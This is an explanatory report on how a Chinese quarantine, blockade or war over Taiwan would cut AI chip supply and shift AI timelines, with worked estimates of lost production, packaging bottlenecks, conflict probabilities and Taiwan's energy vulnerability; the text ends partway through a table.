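# How a Taiwan blockade or war would change AI timelines

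## Two opposite effects of a Taiwan conflict

Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including most of the processors that companies use to train and run AI. A conflict over the island would sharply reduce the supply of new AI chips, which would slow AI development worldwide. But governments might also take charge of AI development under wartime powers, and with emergency money and legal authority they could push parts of it ahead faster than companies do in peacetime. Whether powerful AI would then arrive later or sooner, and by how much, depends on the size of each effect.

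### AI timelines and compute

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually give it as a set of probabilities rather than a single year. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Other forecasts are for AI that automates programming, or for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. A forecaster may expect these milestones in different years, so the claim that a war would delay AI by two years means little unless it specifies which milestone is delayed.

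A conflict can only change the part of a forecast that comes after it. If a blockade in 2030 delayed all later AI work by two years, the median in the figures above would move from 2034 to 2036, but the chance of AGI by 2027 would still be 25%.

Chips affect the forecast through compute, the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. Developers use it for large training runs, the many smaller experiments before them, and serving customers. They also make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get the same result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose a company's physical compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold. With no new chips, it would still grow threefold, or somewhat less, because researchers find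 better methods partly by running experiments, which also take compute.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Nvidia, a company in California, designs its GPUs' circuits with specialized software, much of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. It owns no chip factory, so it sends out each design as a set of files.

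The files go to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry. Foundries make chips that other companies design. They do this in fabs, factories where machines build up circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers over several months. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns with very short-wavelength light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for it. Most of TSMC's leading fabs are in Taiwan, though it also runs one in Arizona.

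A processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. High-bandwidth memory eases this problem by stacking memory chips on top of one another right next to the processor. Its suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both in South Korea, and Micron, an American company with memory plants in Japan and Taiwan.

Advanced packaging then joins the separate processor and memory into one working AI chip. TSMC does this too, mostly in Taiwan. It sets the pieces side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, then attaches that layer to a base that carries power and signals. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the chips on boards and add cooling and network equipment. All three are Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon installs the servers in a data centre, often in the United States.

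| Step | Main companies | Main locations | If Taiwan were cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States | Continues, with fewer places to send the files |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Continues, without its customers in Taiwan |
| Fab | TSMC | Taiwan, some in Arizona | Stops, except at sites abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | Continues in large part, but lacks processors to join |
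| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Stops, except at sites abroad |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Plants abroad run short of chips |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration, to the whole set of inputs behind AI. The index is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, because a single firm does close to 90% of it (90 × 90 = 8,100). High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal-sized companies, and cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about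 seven.

Akimitsu also argues that the danger of a bottleneck is losing the input altogether. A higher price does little damage, since the input makes up only a small share of the final product's cost. The buyers of AI chips are rich and would pay almost any price, but in a Taiwan conflict there would be little to buy in the short run.

However, the index counts companies regardless of where they produce, so TSMC's packaging work would score the same if half of it took place in Arizona, out of reach of Chinese ships. Estimating the share of AI chips that a conflict would stop therefore requires counting capacity by site. The step with the least capacity outside Taiwan would limit the supply of finished chips. If sites outside Taiwan could make 20% of the former supply of processors but package only 10%, the world would get 10% of its former supply of finished chips, however much memory South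 Korea produced.

### Installed stock and yearly production

The installed stock is all the AI chips already running in data centres, and yearly production is what the supply chain adds to it. A conflict over Taiwan would disrupt production, but most of the installed stock is outside Taiwan.

A small example shows how the two relate when an industry grows fast. Let production double every year: 1 unit, then 2, 4 and 8. After four years the stock is 15 units, and the next year's production, 16 units, is larger than everything made before. Now let a conflict remove 80% of that year's production:

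stock after one year = old stock + production × (1 − share lost) = 15 + 16 × 0.2 = 18.2

Without the conflict, the stock of compute would have reached 31 units. With it, the stock ends the year at 59% of that level, which is still more than it was at the start. If the loss lasts a second year, in which production would have been 32 units, the stock reaches 24.6 units instead of 63, or 39% of what it would have been. These results depend on the assumed growth rates and losses.

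Although Taiwan makes most AI chips, the conflict in the example leaves existing compute intact and takes away growth. The gap to the peacetime path widens throughout the outage, the period when Taiwan's chips do not reach their buyers. The outage may begin before any shooting and continue long after a ceasefire if the fabs are destroyed.

The example also leaves out chips wearing out. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI processors lose their value much faster than the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s because more efficient generations replace them. During an outage, few new chips would be on sale, so owners would keep old ones running and the stock would shrink mainly through breakdowns. The calculation can account for this by multiplying the old stock by the share that survives the year. If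 10% of the old stock is lost, the first-year result falls from 18.2 to 16.7.

### Quarantine, blockade, war and mobilization

In a quarantine, a state controls shipping through inspections, usually by its coast guard, and presents this as law enforcement. Some cargo may still get through. In a blockade, the military closes the island's ports and airspace, which can stop the fabs without damaging them because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. War means open fighting, from missile strikes to troop landings.

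Forecasts can look contradictory when "use of force" and "war" are used loosely. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023. It reported that a significant proportion of experts thought some use of force by China was likely within ten years, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. These findings can both be true, because China could use force without invading.

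Mobilization is a state's use of orders, money and emergency powers to direct industry toward its own goals. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president fund production and require companies to fill government orders first. For AI, mobilization could include pooling several companies' compute in one project. Pooling doesn't increase the total number of chips, but it can give a single project far more of them than any one company had.

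### How the question arose

In 2022, as tension over Taiwan rose, semiconductor specialists discussed what would happen if the island's chip industry shut down. New fabs would take years to build. Even then, much of the knowledge needed to get a high share of working chips from each wafer would be missing, because engineers in Taiwan hold it. These early discussions covered only the chip supply, not what governments might do with the AI chips already in place.

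*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay from the first half of 2026, builds partly on that discussion and widens it. It mainly argues that China might well blockade or invade Taiwan for long-standing reasons unrelated to AI, before either the Chinese or the American government takes AGI seriously, and that published timelines mostly leave this possibility out. Forecasters tend to assume that a conflict over Taiwan would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, Chinese leaders consider a blockade or an invasion only in response to the American lead in compute.

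The argument is stronger for people who expect advanced AI later. The essay originally said that the *AI 2027* forecasters now expected the decisive acceleration in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, objected in the comments that this was a misleading reading of their new model, and the essay now attributes this view to only some of them. According to a footnote, anyone confident that we will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

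According to the essay, a conflict would almost certainly slow AI through its effect on compute. The recovery estimates it cites range from 20 months to about 15 years. The essay also suggests that securitization, the point at which leaders begin to treat AI as a matter of national security, would probably lead to secret projects like the Manhattan Project if it happened during a war, along with attacks on fabs and data centres and little room for safety research.

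These arguments don't show that government control would speed up AI. The essay does not claim that a secret project would be faster than the companies, and it adds that mutual sabotage could delay AGI considerably. One commenter expects Washington to merge the leading companies, but thinks the merged project would reach its goals far later because it could not obtain more compute. The possible gain is clearer in a prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, which contrasts the disruption of chip supply with a boost from military research. Traders there gave shorter timelines an 18% chance. The essay calls its remarks "mostly just speculation" and asks people with more knowledge to model the effects properly.

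### The order of the estimate

Such a model has to begin with the conflict itself, since a six-week quarantine and a war that destroys the fabs have little in common, and with its date. Next come the share of AI chip production that stops and the time other sites need to replace it. Those two figures give the number of missing chips, which then has to become a delay in months or years. The United States and China would not lose equally, and the balance between them bears on what each government would do. That leads to the powers a state has over AI companies in an emergency, and to the separate matter of whether it would use them to direct the most advanced work. The last step is a subtraction:

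net change in arrival date = delay from lost chips − time gained through mobilization

If one effect delayed powerful AI by 24 months and the other sped it up by 6, it would arrive 18 months later. But the two effects are not independent. A government that takes over AI development during an outage has to work with the chips that remain, so any estimate of the speedup must assume a chip shortage. An estimate based on a well-supplied peacetime project would include compute that the outage had removed.

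## What kind of conflict, and when

The effect of a Taiwan conflict on AI depends mostly on how long it interrupts Taiwan's chip output. Three scenarios cover most of the range: a quarantine of about three months, a blockade of about a year, and a war that stops output for three years or more. These durations are assumptions, and a reader who expects a longer blockade can substitute another number.

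### Three scenarios

| Scenario | What China does | Assumed disruption | Fabs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Coast guard inspects ships and turns some back | About 3 months | Intact, mostly still running |
| Blockade | Navy and air force close ports and airspace | About 1 year | Intact, but idle for months |
| War | Missile strikes, perhaps a landing | 3 years or more | In ruins, or without staff, power and supplies |

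Finished chips are small and valuable, so they usually leave Taiwan by air. If coast guard ships stopped freighters, much of that air route would stay open. Most of the harm would come from late deliveries of fuel and chemicals, and from shipping companies staying away. A blockade would also close the airspace, so almost nothing would get out. In a war, the fabs would be at risk too, and six weeks of missile strikes could stop production for years.

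A quarantine could turn into a blockade if someone refuses to obey it. If Taiwanese or American warships escort a freighter past China's coast guard, Beijing has to let it through or send its navy. A blockade could become a war if someone fires on an escort, or if Taiwan holds out and Beijing decides to land troops. It could also end in a bargain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might use a blockade, or the seizure of some outlying islands, to win concessions such as looser American export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML. The fabs would then restart undamaged. China could also skip the milder steps and open with missile strikes, since a quarantine would give the United States time to prepare.

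Because one scenario can lead to another, a forecaster can't treat a quarantine as a three-month problem. Suppose that out of 100 quarantines, 70 end after 3 months, 20 grow into blockades and last 12 months in all, and 10 end in wars that stop production for 36 months:

average disruption = (70 × 3 + 20 × 12 + 10 × 36) / 100 = 8.1 months

Most of these quarantines end within three months, but the average is eight months, and the ten that escalate to war account for 44% of the total. These shares are invented, but with any plausible numbers, the small chance of escalation accounts for much of the expected loss.

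### The situation in December 2026

In early November, China's military and coast guard massed more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific and around Taiwan without announcing an exercise. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) quotes a senior Taiwanese security official as saying that the forces simulated attacks on cities and on other militaries. The official called the deployment larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's last formally named drill against Taiwan, and thought that Beijing was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific. China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine.

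Two American research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, also saw the exercise as a rehearsal for isolating Taiwan. According to their report, summarised in World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026), four task groups from all three of China's coastal commands were between Taiwan and Guam, the American island from which help might come, while at least six coast guard ships and an unknown number of warships were around Taiwan itself. The report adds that China may have kept the exercise unannounced to make such deployments look normal, which would give its opponents less warning of a real blockade. Chip buyers would also have less warning, and so less time to build up stocks.

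Other analysts are more cautious. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. It was not a blockade, although an animated map that spread on social media showed one. France 24's *What we know about China's military exercises around Taiwan* reported that civilian ships kept moving and that a container ship left the port of Kaohsiung on 3 November, at the height of the activity. By 9 November, Taiwan counted only eight Chinese ships nearby. The episode is better evidence of China's naval capabilities than of its leaders' decisions.

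On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* notes that this is Washington's long-standing position. It falls short of the explicit opposition that Beijing wants. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained open, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, Washington issued new rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American AI computing power through data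 centres abroad.

Politics in Taiwan could instead make conflict more likely. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing accuses of seeking independence, won 10 of the 22 top local posts on 28 November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judges that this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections. If Beijing is waiting for a friendlier government in Taipei, it might lose patience around those elections.

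Xi has dismissed senior generals. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, repeats a suggestion that he removed those who were not fully committed to having the army ready for a Taiwan war by 2027, but it gives no evidence for this motive. Even if the suggestion is right, the army has lost experienced commanders, so the dismissals could make an invasion less likely in the next year or two and more likely after that.

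### Does China plan to invade in 2027?

The year 2027 comes up so often because it is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by that year. According to the annual threat assessment released in March by ODNI (2026), the office at the head of the US intelligence agencies, Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Intelligence* that this contradicts the many people who took 2027 as a date for the invasion itself. The assessment also says that Chinese officials see a landing as extremely difficult, with a high risk of failure.

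The US assesses that China is not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, although the Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by that year (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). Both statements can be true because an army can be ready for a war that its leaders have not chosen to fight. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists consider the new assessment faulty.

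A larger gap for estimating lost chips is that the assessment's public text on military action covers only an invasion, as the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, observes. It therefore gives no indication of how likely a quarantine or blockade is in 2027, though China could start either with far less risk than an invasion. The intelligence agencies also expect Chinese leaders to lower tension with Washington when doing so buys them time to strengthen their position, so the friendly tone in Shenzhen is weak evidence about the years after 2027.

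### What forecasters expect

Prediction markets gave higher odds of an invasion than the intelligence assessment might suggest. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reported that in the first half of 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* reported that in spring 2026, traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, put the chance at 20% by the end of 2027.

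Neither source gives the exact terms on which these markets would resolve. A market on "invasion" might or might not count the capture of a small island near the Chinese coast, or missile strikes without a landing. According to the essay, the Manifold questions seem to leave out blockades, and markets on more limited conflicts stood higher. If so, traders put the chance of a conflict that interrupts chip exports before 2030 above 37%. But a market on limited conflict may also count a naval clash that delays no cargo, so we can't treat its price as the chance of a blockade.

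The odds also become outdated as the period they cover gets shorter. Polymarket's 20% applied to roughly 20 months. If the risk were spread evenly and nothing else had changed, about 13 or 14% would remain for the 13 months left at the start of December, so quoting the old figure now overstates what the traders believed.

Such forecasts are easier to combine with AI timelines as yearly rates. Manifold's two figures imply a 15% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 and a 78% chance of none before then. If there has been none by the start of 2028, the chance over the next two years is therefore 15/78, or 19%, which is about 10% a year. The true rate may be lower, because Manifold uses play money and people on any market have little incentive to tie up funds for years to correct an overpriced long shot. The essay's author considered 22% a bit high and had bet against it.

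### How timing matters

Take 4% a year as an illustrative rate for a conflict serious enough to interrupt chip supply. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.96, and the chance of getting through several years is 0.96 multiplied by itself once for each year. So:

chance that conflict comes first = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)^(years until the milestone)

With two years to go, this gives 1 − 0.96² = 8%. With ten years it gives 34%.

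| Yearly rate | Milestone in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 4% | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

Two people who agree about China can still disagree about whether an AI forecast should include a war, because one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in the late 2030s.

The median date alone is misleading when a forecast is spread over many years. The *My AI Opinions* forecast can be split at 2027, 2034 and 2045 into four equally likely periods, represented here by AGI arriving in 1, 5, 14 and 29 years. If the chance of conflict is 4% a year, the chance that it comes before AGI is 4%, 18%, 44% and 69% respectively, which averages 34%. Using only the median date of 2034, eight years away, would give 28%. The average is higher because the later periods leave much more time for a conflict to start.

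The formula gives the chance that a conflict starts before the milestone and so could change its date. The size of the change depends on how early the conflict starts. If it starts six months before the milestone, developers will already have installed nearly all the chips they need, and the delay may be close to zero.

### AI as a cause of conflict

So far we have assumed that the yearly rate of conflict doesn't depend on AI. That is reasonable if China acts for long-standing political reasons, such as an election in Taipei or Xi's wish to complete unification in his lifetime, but not if progress in AI itself makes a conflict more likely.

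Scenario writers have mostly imagined the second case, as in *AI 2027*, with its race for compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions another scenario, in which China blockades the island as late as 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. Both are plausible, but a scenario can show only that a chain of events is coherent, not how likely it is.

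Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* makes the more direct claim that Chinese leaders might accept a global depression in return for a lasting lead in AI. It reported on a September 2025 House Oversight Committee hearing, where Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that current trends pointed to human-level AI by 2029. He also warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would set off a "global depression", because Beijing would choke off the flow of chips. The claim about Chinese leaders is the reporter's own inference, and the article quotes no witness who said that expectations about AI were pushing Beijing toward a takeover.

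Some evidence suggests that China does not intend to seize TSMC for its chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. China wanted the island long before large language models existed, whatever its economic value. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government that planned to seize TSMC for its chips would have little reason to reduce its own industry's reliance on them.

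Hsiao's evidence weakens the case that China would invade to capture the fabs, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that China would act to deny them to the United States. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* raises the possibility that China could end up with about as much compute as the United States by cutting off the American supply from Taiwan. The fabs wouldn't have to work afterwards, and the less China's own companies depend on TSMC, the less the move would hurt China.

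AI could also raise the risk by giving an American president more reason to fight for Taiwan, as American companies come to depend more on its chips. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's huge investment in the United States will strengthen that incentive, and argues that protecting factories in Taiwan can't justify a war with China. Beijing may hold back if it expects American intervention, but if it goes ahead anyway, intervention could turn a blockade into a much larger war.

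### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry is a "silicon shield" that protects them because China would damage its own economy by disrupting it. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) accepts that chips deter war but disputes this explanation. It argues that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong motive to invade, since it could seize the fabs and run them. But the fabs depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, specialty chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States. Conquest would be pointless because those deliveries would stop after an invasion. This argument also counters Defense One's conclusion, which depends on China gaining something lasting from the takeover.

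Trade alone doesn't reliably prevent war. Russia's large energy exports didn't prevent its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia later found other buyers. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who holds that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. Each new American restriction on AI chips gives Beijing less reason to expect that. The column in The Straits Times similarly argues that export controls have pushed China to build its own chip supply chain, and may have reduced the harm China would suffer from disrupting the one that serves the United States.

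The shield is therefore strongest against an invasion meant to take over the chip industry, which is probably the least likely motive. If China wants unification for its own sake, losing the chips is one of several harms it would weigh. ODNI names three things that Beijing would consider before using force: the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include chips. The shield may also matter less against a quarantine, which Beijing could relax within days if the economic damage grew too large.

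### What a link does to the estimate

If AI progress and war risk are connected, the yearly risk changes over time, and the direction depends on which argument is right. In one hypothetical scenario, the AI race raises the risk from 4% to 12% a year in the last two years before the milestone, when both governments can see it coming. In another, dependence on TSMC keeps the risk at 2% a year for five years, after which China can do without the company and the risk rises to 6%.

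| Yearly risk | Conflict first, milestone in 2 years | Conflict first, milestone in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% throughout | 8% | 34% |
| 4%, then 12% in the last two years before the milestone | 23% | 44% |
| 2% for five years, then 6% | 4% | 34% |

If the AI race provokes conflict, the risk nearly triples for someone with a two-year timeline and rises by less than a third for someone with a ten-year one. People who expect AI soon can therefore ignore Taiwan only if they believe that leaders in Beijing and Washington won't react to AI before it arrives. If the shield fades instead, the near-term risk halves and the ten-year risk stays the same.

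If fast AI progress makes war more likely, it is harder to measure how much a war delays AI. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, progress is fast in 50 and AGI would arrive in 4 years without a war, while in the other 50 it would take 12. Fast progress provokes more wars, so war comes before AGI in 15 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones, and each war delays AGI by 2 years. AGI then arrives after 8 years on average in the 20 futures with a war, and after 8.5 years in the 80 without one. War seems to bring AGI forward by six months, even though every war delayed it by two years. A forecaster who compares the expected AGI date if there is a war with the expected date if there isn't will make this mistake. Measuring the delay requires comparing the same future with and without the war.

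The motive for a conflict affects its length too. If China wants to take compute away from the United States, it has little reason to spare the fabs, so the three-year outage becomes more likely. If it wants concessions on technology, it gains more from a blockade it can lift. If AI has nothing to do with the decision, the fabs may survive or be destroyed by accident, depending on where the fighting takes place.

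## How much AI chip production would stop

Production sites outside Taiwan would keep working in all three scenarios, but in late 2026 they could supply only about 3% of the world's AI chips, mainly because so little advanced packaging is done there. The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on what happens to Taiwan's own fabs, which would keep working for as long as they have power and can ship their chips abroad.

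### What "over 90%" measures

In 2021, the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group published a figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the world's 2019 factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres. Logic chips calculate rather than store data, and nanometre figures name manufacturing generations, with smaller ones being newer. Articles on Taiwan often claim that the island makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips. Akimitsu gives 92% for leading-edge fabrication and labels it a 2025 figure, but takes it from a study published in 2021. The 2019 data predates both the AI boom and TSMC's first fab in Arizona.

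Newer figures are lower or measure something else. Insurance Journal (2026) put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62% in February, and TSMC's share of foundry revenue, including revenue from its sites abroad, at 70%. The Cipher Brief cites an estimate that Taiwan had 46% of all chipmaking capacity in December 2023, but that includes capacity for simple chips used in cars and appliances.

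None of these figures is specific to AI chips, whose production is more concentrated than that of advanced logic as a whole. The 38% of advanced logic made elsewhere includes many processors for phones and personal computers. By Akimitsu's figures, Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI processors, and TSMC makes all of Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs and AMD's AI chips, so nearly all AI processors outside China come from TSMC. The estimate therefore depends on how many of them TSMC makes outside Taiwan.

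### Wafers made outside Taiwan

TSMC's main site abroad is in Phoenix, Arizona, where one fab began volume production in late 2024 and has since moved to 4-nanometre chips, according to MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), a Russian trade report. That generation suits Nvidia's Blackwell processors but not their successor, Rubin, which needs 3 nanometres. TSMC has finished building a second fab there and plans high-volume production from the third quarter of 2027, Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported. It will make 3-nanometre chips, according to ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona*. Construction on a fifth phase was due to start on 4 December. Even so, 13 of the nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC is developing worldwide are in Taiwan.

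TSMC doesn't publish its AI wafer output by site, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $46.7 billion. According to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), 69% of wafer revenue came from the 5-nanometre generation, which includes 4 nanometres, and newer ones. Assume an average price of $22,000 a wafer:

leading-edge wafers per quarter = $46.7 billion × 0.69 / $22,000 ≈ 1.5 million

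When TSMC announced the Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. At that level, Arizona makes 4% of the company's leading-edge wafers. The true share may be a few points higher, because TSMC may have expanded the fab and because some of TSMC's revenue comes from services other than wafers.

Arizona's share of AI wafers could rise in an emergency. The site also makes chips for Apple and Qualcomm (The Korea Times, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*, 2026), and TSMC could use that capacity for AI chips instead. If AI accounts for a third of TSMC's leading-edge wafers and Arizona made only AI chips, its share of AI wafers would triple to about 12%.

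Other companies would add little in the first year. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and is investing about $45 billion in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer. Intel has fabs in Arizona. Samsung and Intel would keep making the few AI chips already designed for their fabs, but Nvidia couldn't quickly move its existing designs to them, because getting a chip working on a new manufacturing process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Chinese foundries also make AI chips, mainly for Chinese buyers. Sites outside Taiwan and China could supply perhaps 5% of the usual AI wafers immediately, and up to about 12% if Arizona's other customers gave up their places.

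### Why packaging is the scarcest step

AI processors made in Arizona can't be used until advanced packaging joins them to memory. Nvidia's first AI wafer made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Stratechery reports that Arizona's chips also go to Taiwan for testing. If a blockade cut that route, Nvidia could store the wafers and package them later, but they would add no compute in the meantime.

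As of late 2026, TSMC has no packaging plant operating in Arizona. It planned to start building two there early in the year, and MForum.ru expected the first to reach volume production only by 2028.

The other large project is a campus that Amkor, an American packaging company, is building in Arizona. In June, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor. In September, Amkor added a second phase, which would expand the campus from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres of cleanroom (dust-free production space). Amkor calls the campus the first contract packaging site in the United States for high-volume advanced work, but says in the same announcement that it is "being developed". The second phase will not be complete until the end of 2029.

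Intel runs advanced packaging in New Mexico, using its own methods. A processor designed for TSMC's packaging would need a redesign and months of testing before Intel could package it there. The United States therefore has working advanced packaging in late 2026, but no high-volume line for the AI processors that TSMC makes in Arizona.

The tenth of the world's advanced packaging that TSMC doesn't do is not all abroad, since ASE, the largest independent packaging company, is also Taiwanese. If half of that tenth is outside Taiwan, the world would keep 5% of its packaging on paper. Some of it would not suit the processors that Arizona makes, so 3% is a reasonable middle estimate. Assume also that 90% of high-bandwidth memory would still be available, most of it from South Korea. The scarcest of the three inputs then sets the output:

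surviving output abroad = smallest of (wafers, packaging, memory) = smallest of (5%, 3%, 90%) = 3%

Using all of Arizona's wafer capacity for AI chips would raise the surviving wafer supply to 12%, but AI chip production would stay at 3% because packaging would still limit it. Doubling packaging capacity abroad instead would raise production to 5%, at which point wafers would become the limit. An estimate that counts only wafers can therefore overstate surviving production by a factor of two to four.

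### How a fab stops

Sites in Taiwan account for the other 97%. Their most obvious weakness is electricity, because fabs run day and night and a short interruption can ruin the wafers inside. This happened on a small scale in Arizona in the third quarter of 2025, when a company that supplies the fab with gases lost power, though the fab itself did not. Production stopped for several hours, TSMC scrapped several thousand wafers, and the site's quarterly profit fell by 99%, MForum.ru reported.

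Almost half of Taiwan's electricity comes from imported liquefied natural gas and another 30% from imported coal, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. The island can store a few months' worth of coal but only a few weeks' worth of gas.

Fabs also need a steady supply of imported chemicals and gases. A fab that ran out of one essential chemical would have to stop, even if it had full power. The quantities are small enough to fly in, but many of the materials are hazardous, so civilian planes would need special permission to carry them.

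If the airspace closed, Taiwan's fabs could run normally but couldn't supply anyone abroad. Chips stuck in Taiwan don't count as surviving output during a blockade, but they would reach buyers when it ended. If the fabs had power, the loss would therefore be smaller than a simple count of shipments suggests.

Losing foreign engineers would reduce output more slowly. ASML and other equipment makers send staff to Taiwan to maintain their machines, and the governments of those workers would probably tell them to leave. TSMC's own engineers could do much of the maintenance for a time, but output would then fall over weeks or months as machines broke down and spare parts ran out.

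In a war, missiles could stop the fabs by damaging the power grid. A wargame from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, assumes that each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity and that Taiwan can restore 1,738 megawatts a week. China would then need about 212 tons of bombs a week to cancel out the repairs (1,738 / 8.2). If Taiwan had a hardened grid and faster repair crews, China would need four times as much under the game's assumptions.

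### The CSIS blockade wargame

The same project is the most detailed public attempt to work out how a blockade would affect Taiwan's electricity. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games set in 2028. In 21 of them, each side stayed at a fixed level of force. China's levels ranged from coast guard boardings, through submarines and mines, then attacks on ships at sea, to a wider war. Taiwan and the United States had four levels of their own. Each of these games simulated 20 weeks in one-week turns. In the other five games, outside experts could escalate as they chose, and two ended in general war.

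For each week, the researchers worked out which merchant ships would be willing to sail, how many would get through, and then how their cargo would affect Taiwan's electricity, industry and population. In every scenario, natural gas ran out in about ten days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted about seven weeks and oil about 20.

If nothing gets through to Taiwan, its electricity falls to 20% of normal by the ninth week, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). That is roughly the share that doesn't come from gas (half) or coal (30%). With bigger stocks and rationing plans, electricity is still at 80% in week eight. If Taiwan instead replaces more of its coal and nuclear power with gas and renewables, electricity is already down to 20% by week eight.

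American escorts could restore Taiwan's electricity supply. In one war game, Chinese forces attacked ships at sea while American and Taiwanese warships protected convoys. Electricity fell to 35% of normal and recovered fully within the 20 weeks, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships. Without American help, Chinese submarines and mines alone destroyed 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan.

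The model gives chipmaking priority over most other industry until the population's safety is at risk:

| Electricity, share of normal | Electricity for chips and electronics, share of normal |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | Largely protected |
| 40% | 56% |
| 20% | 8% |

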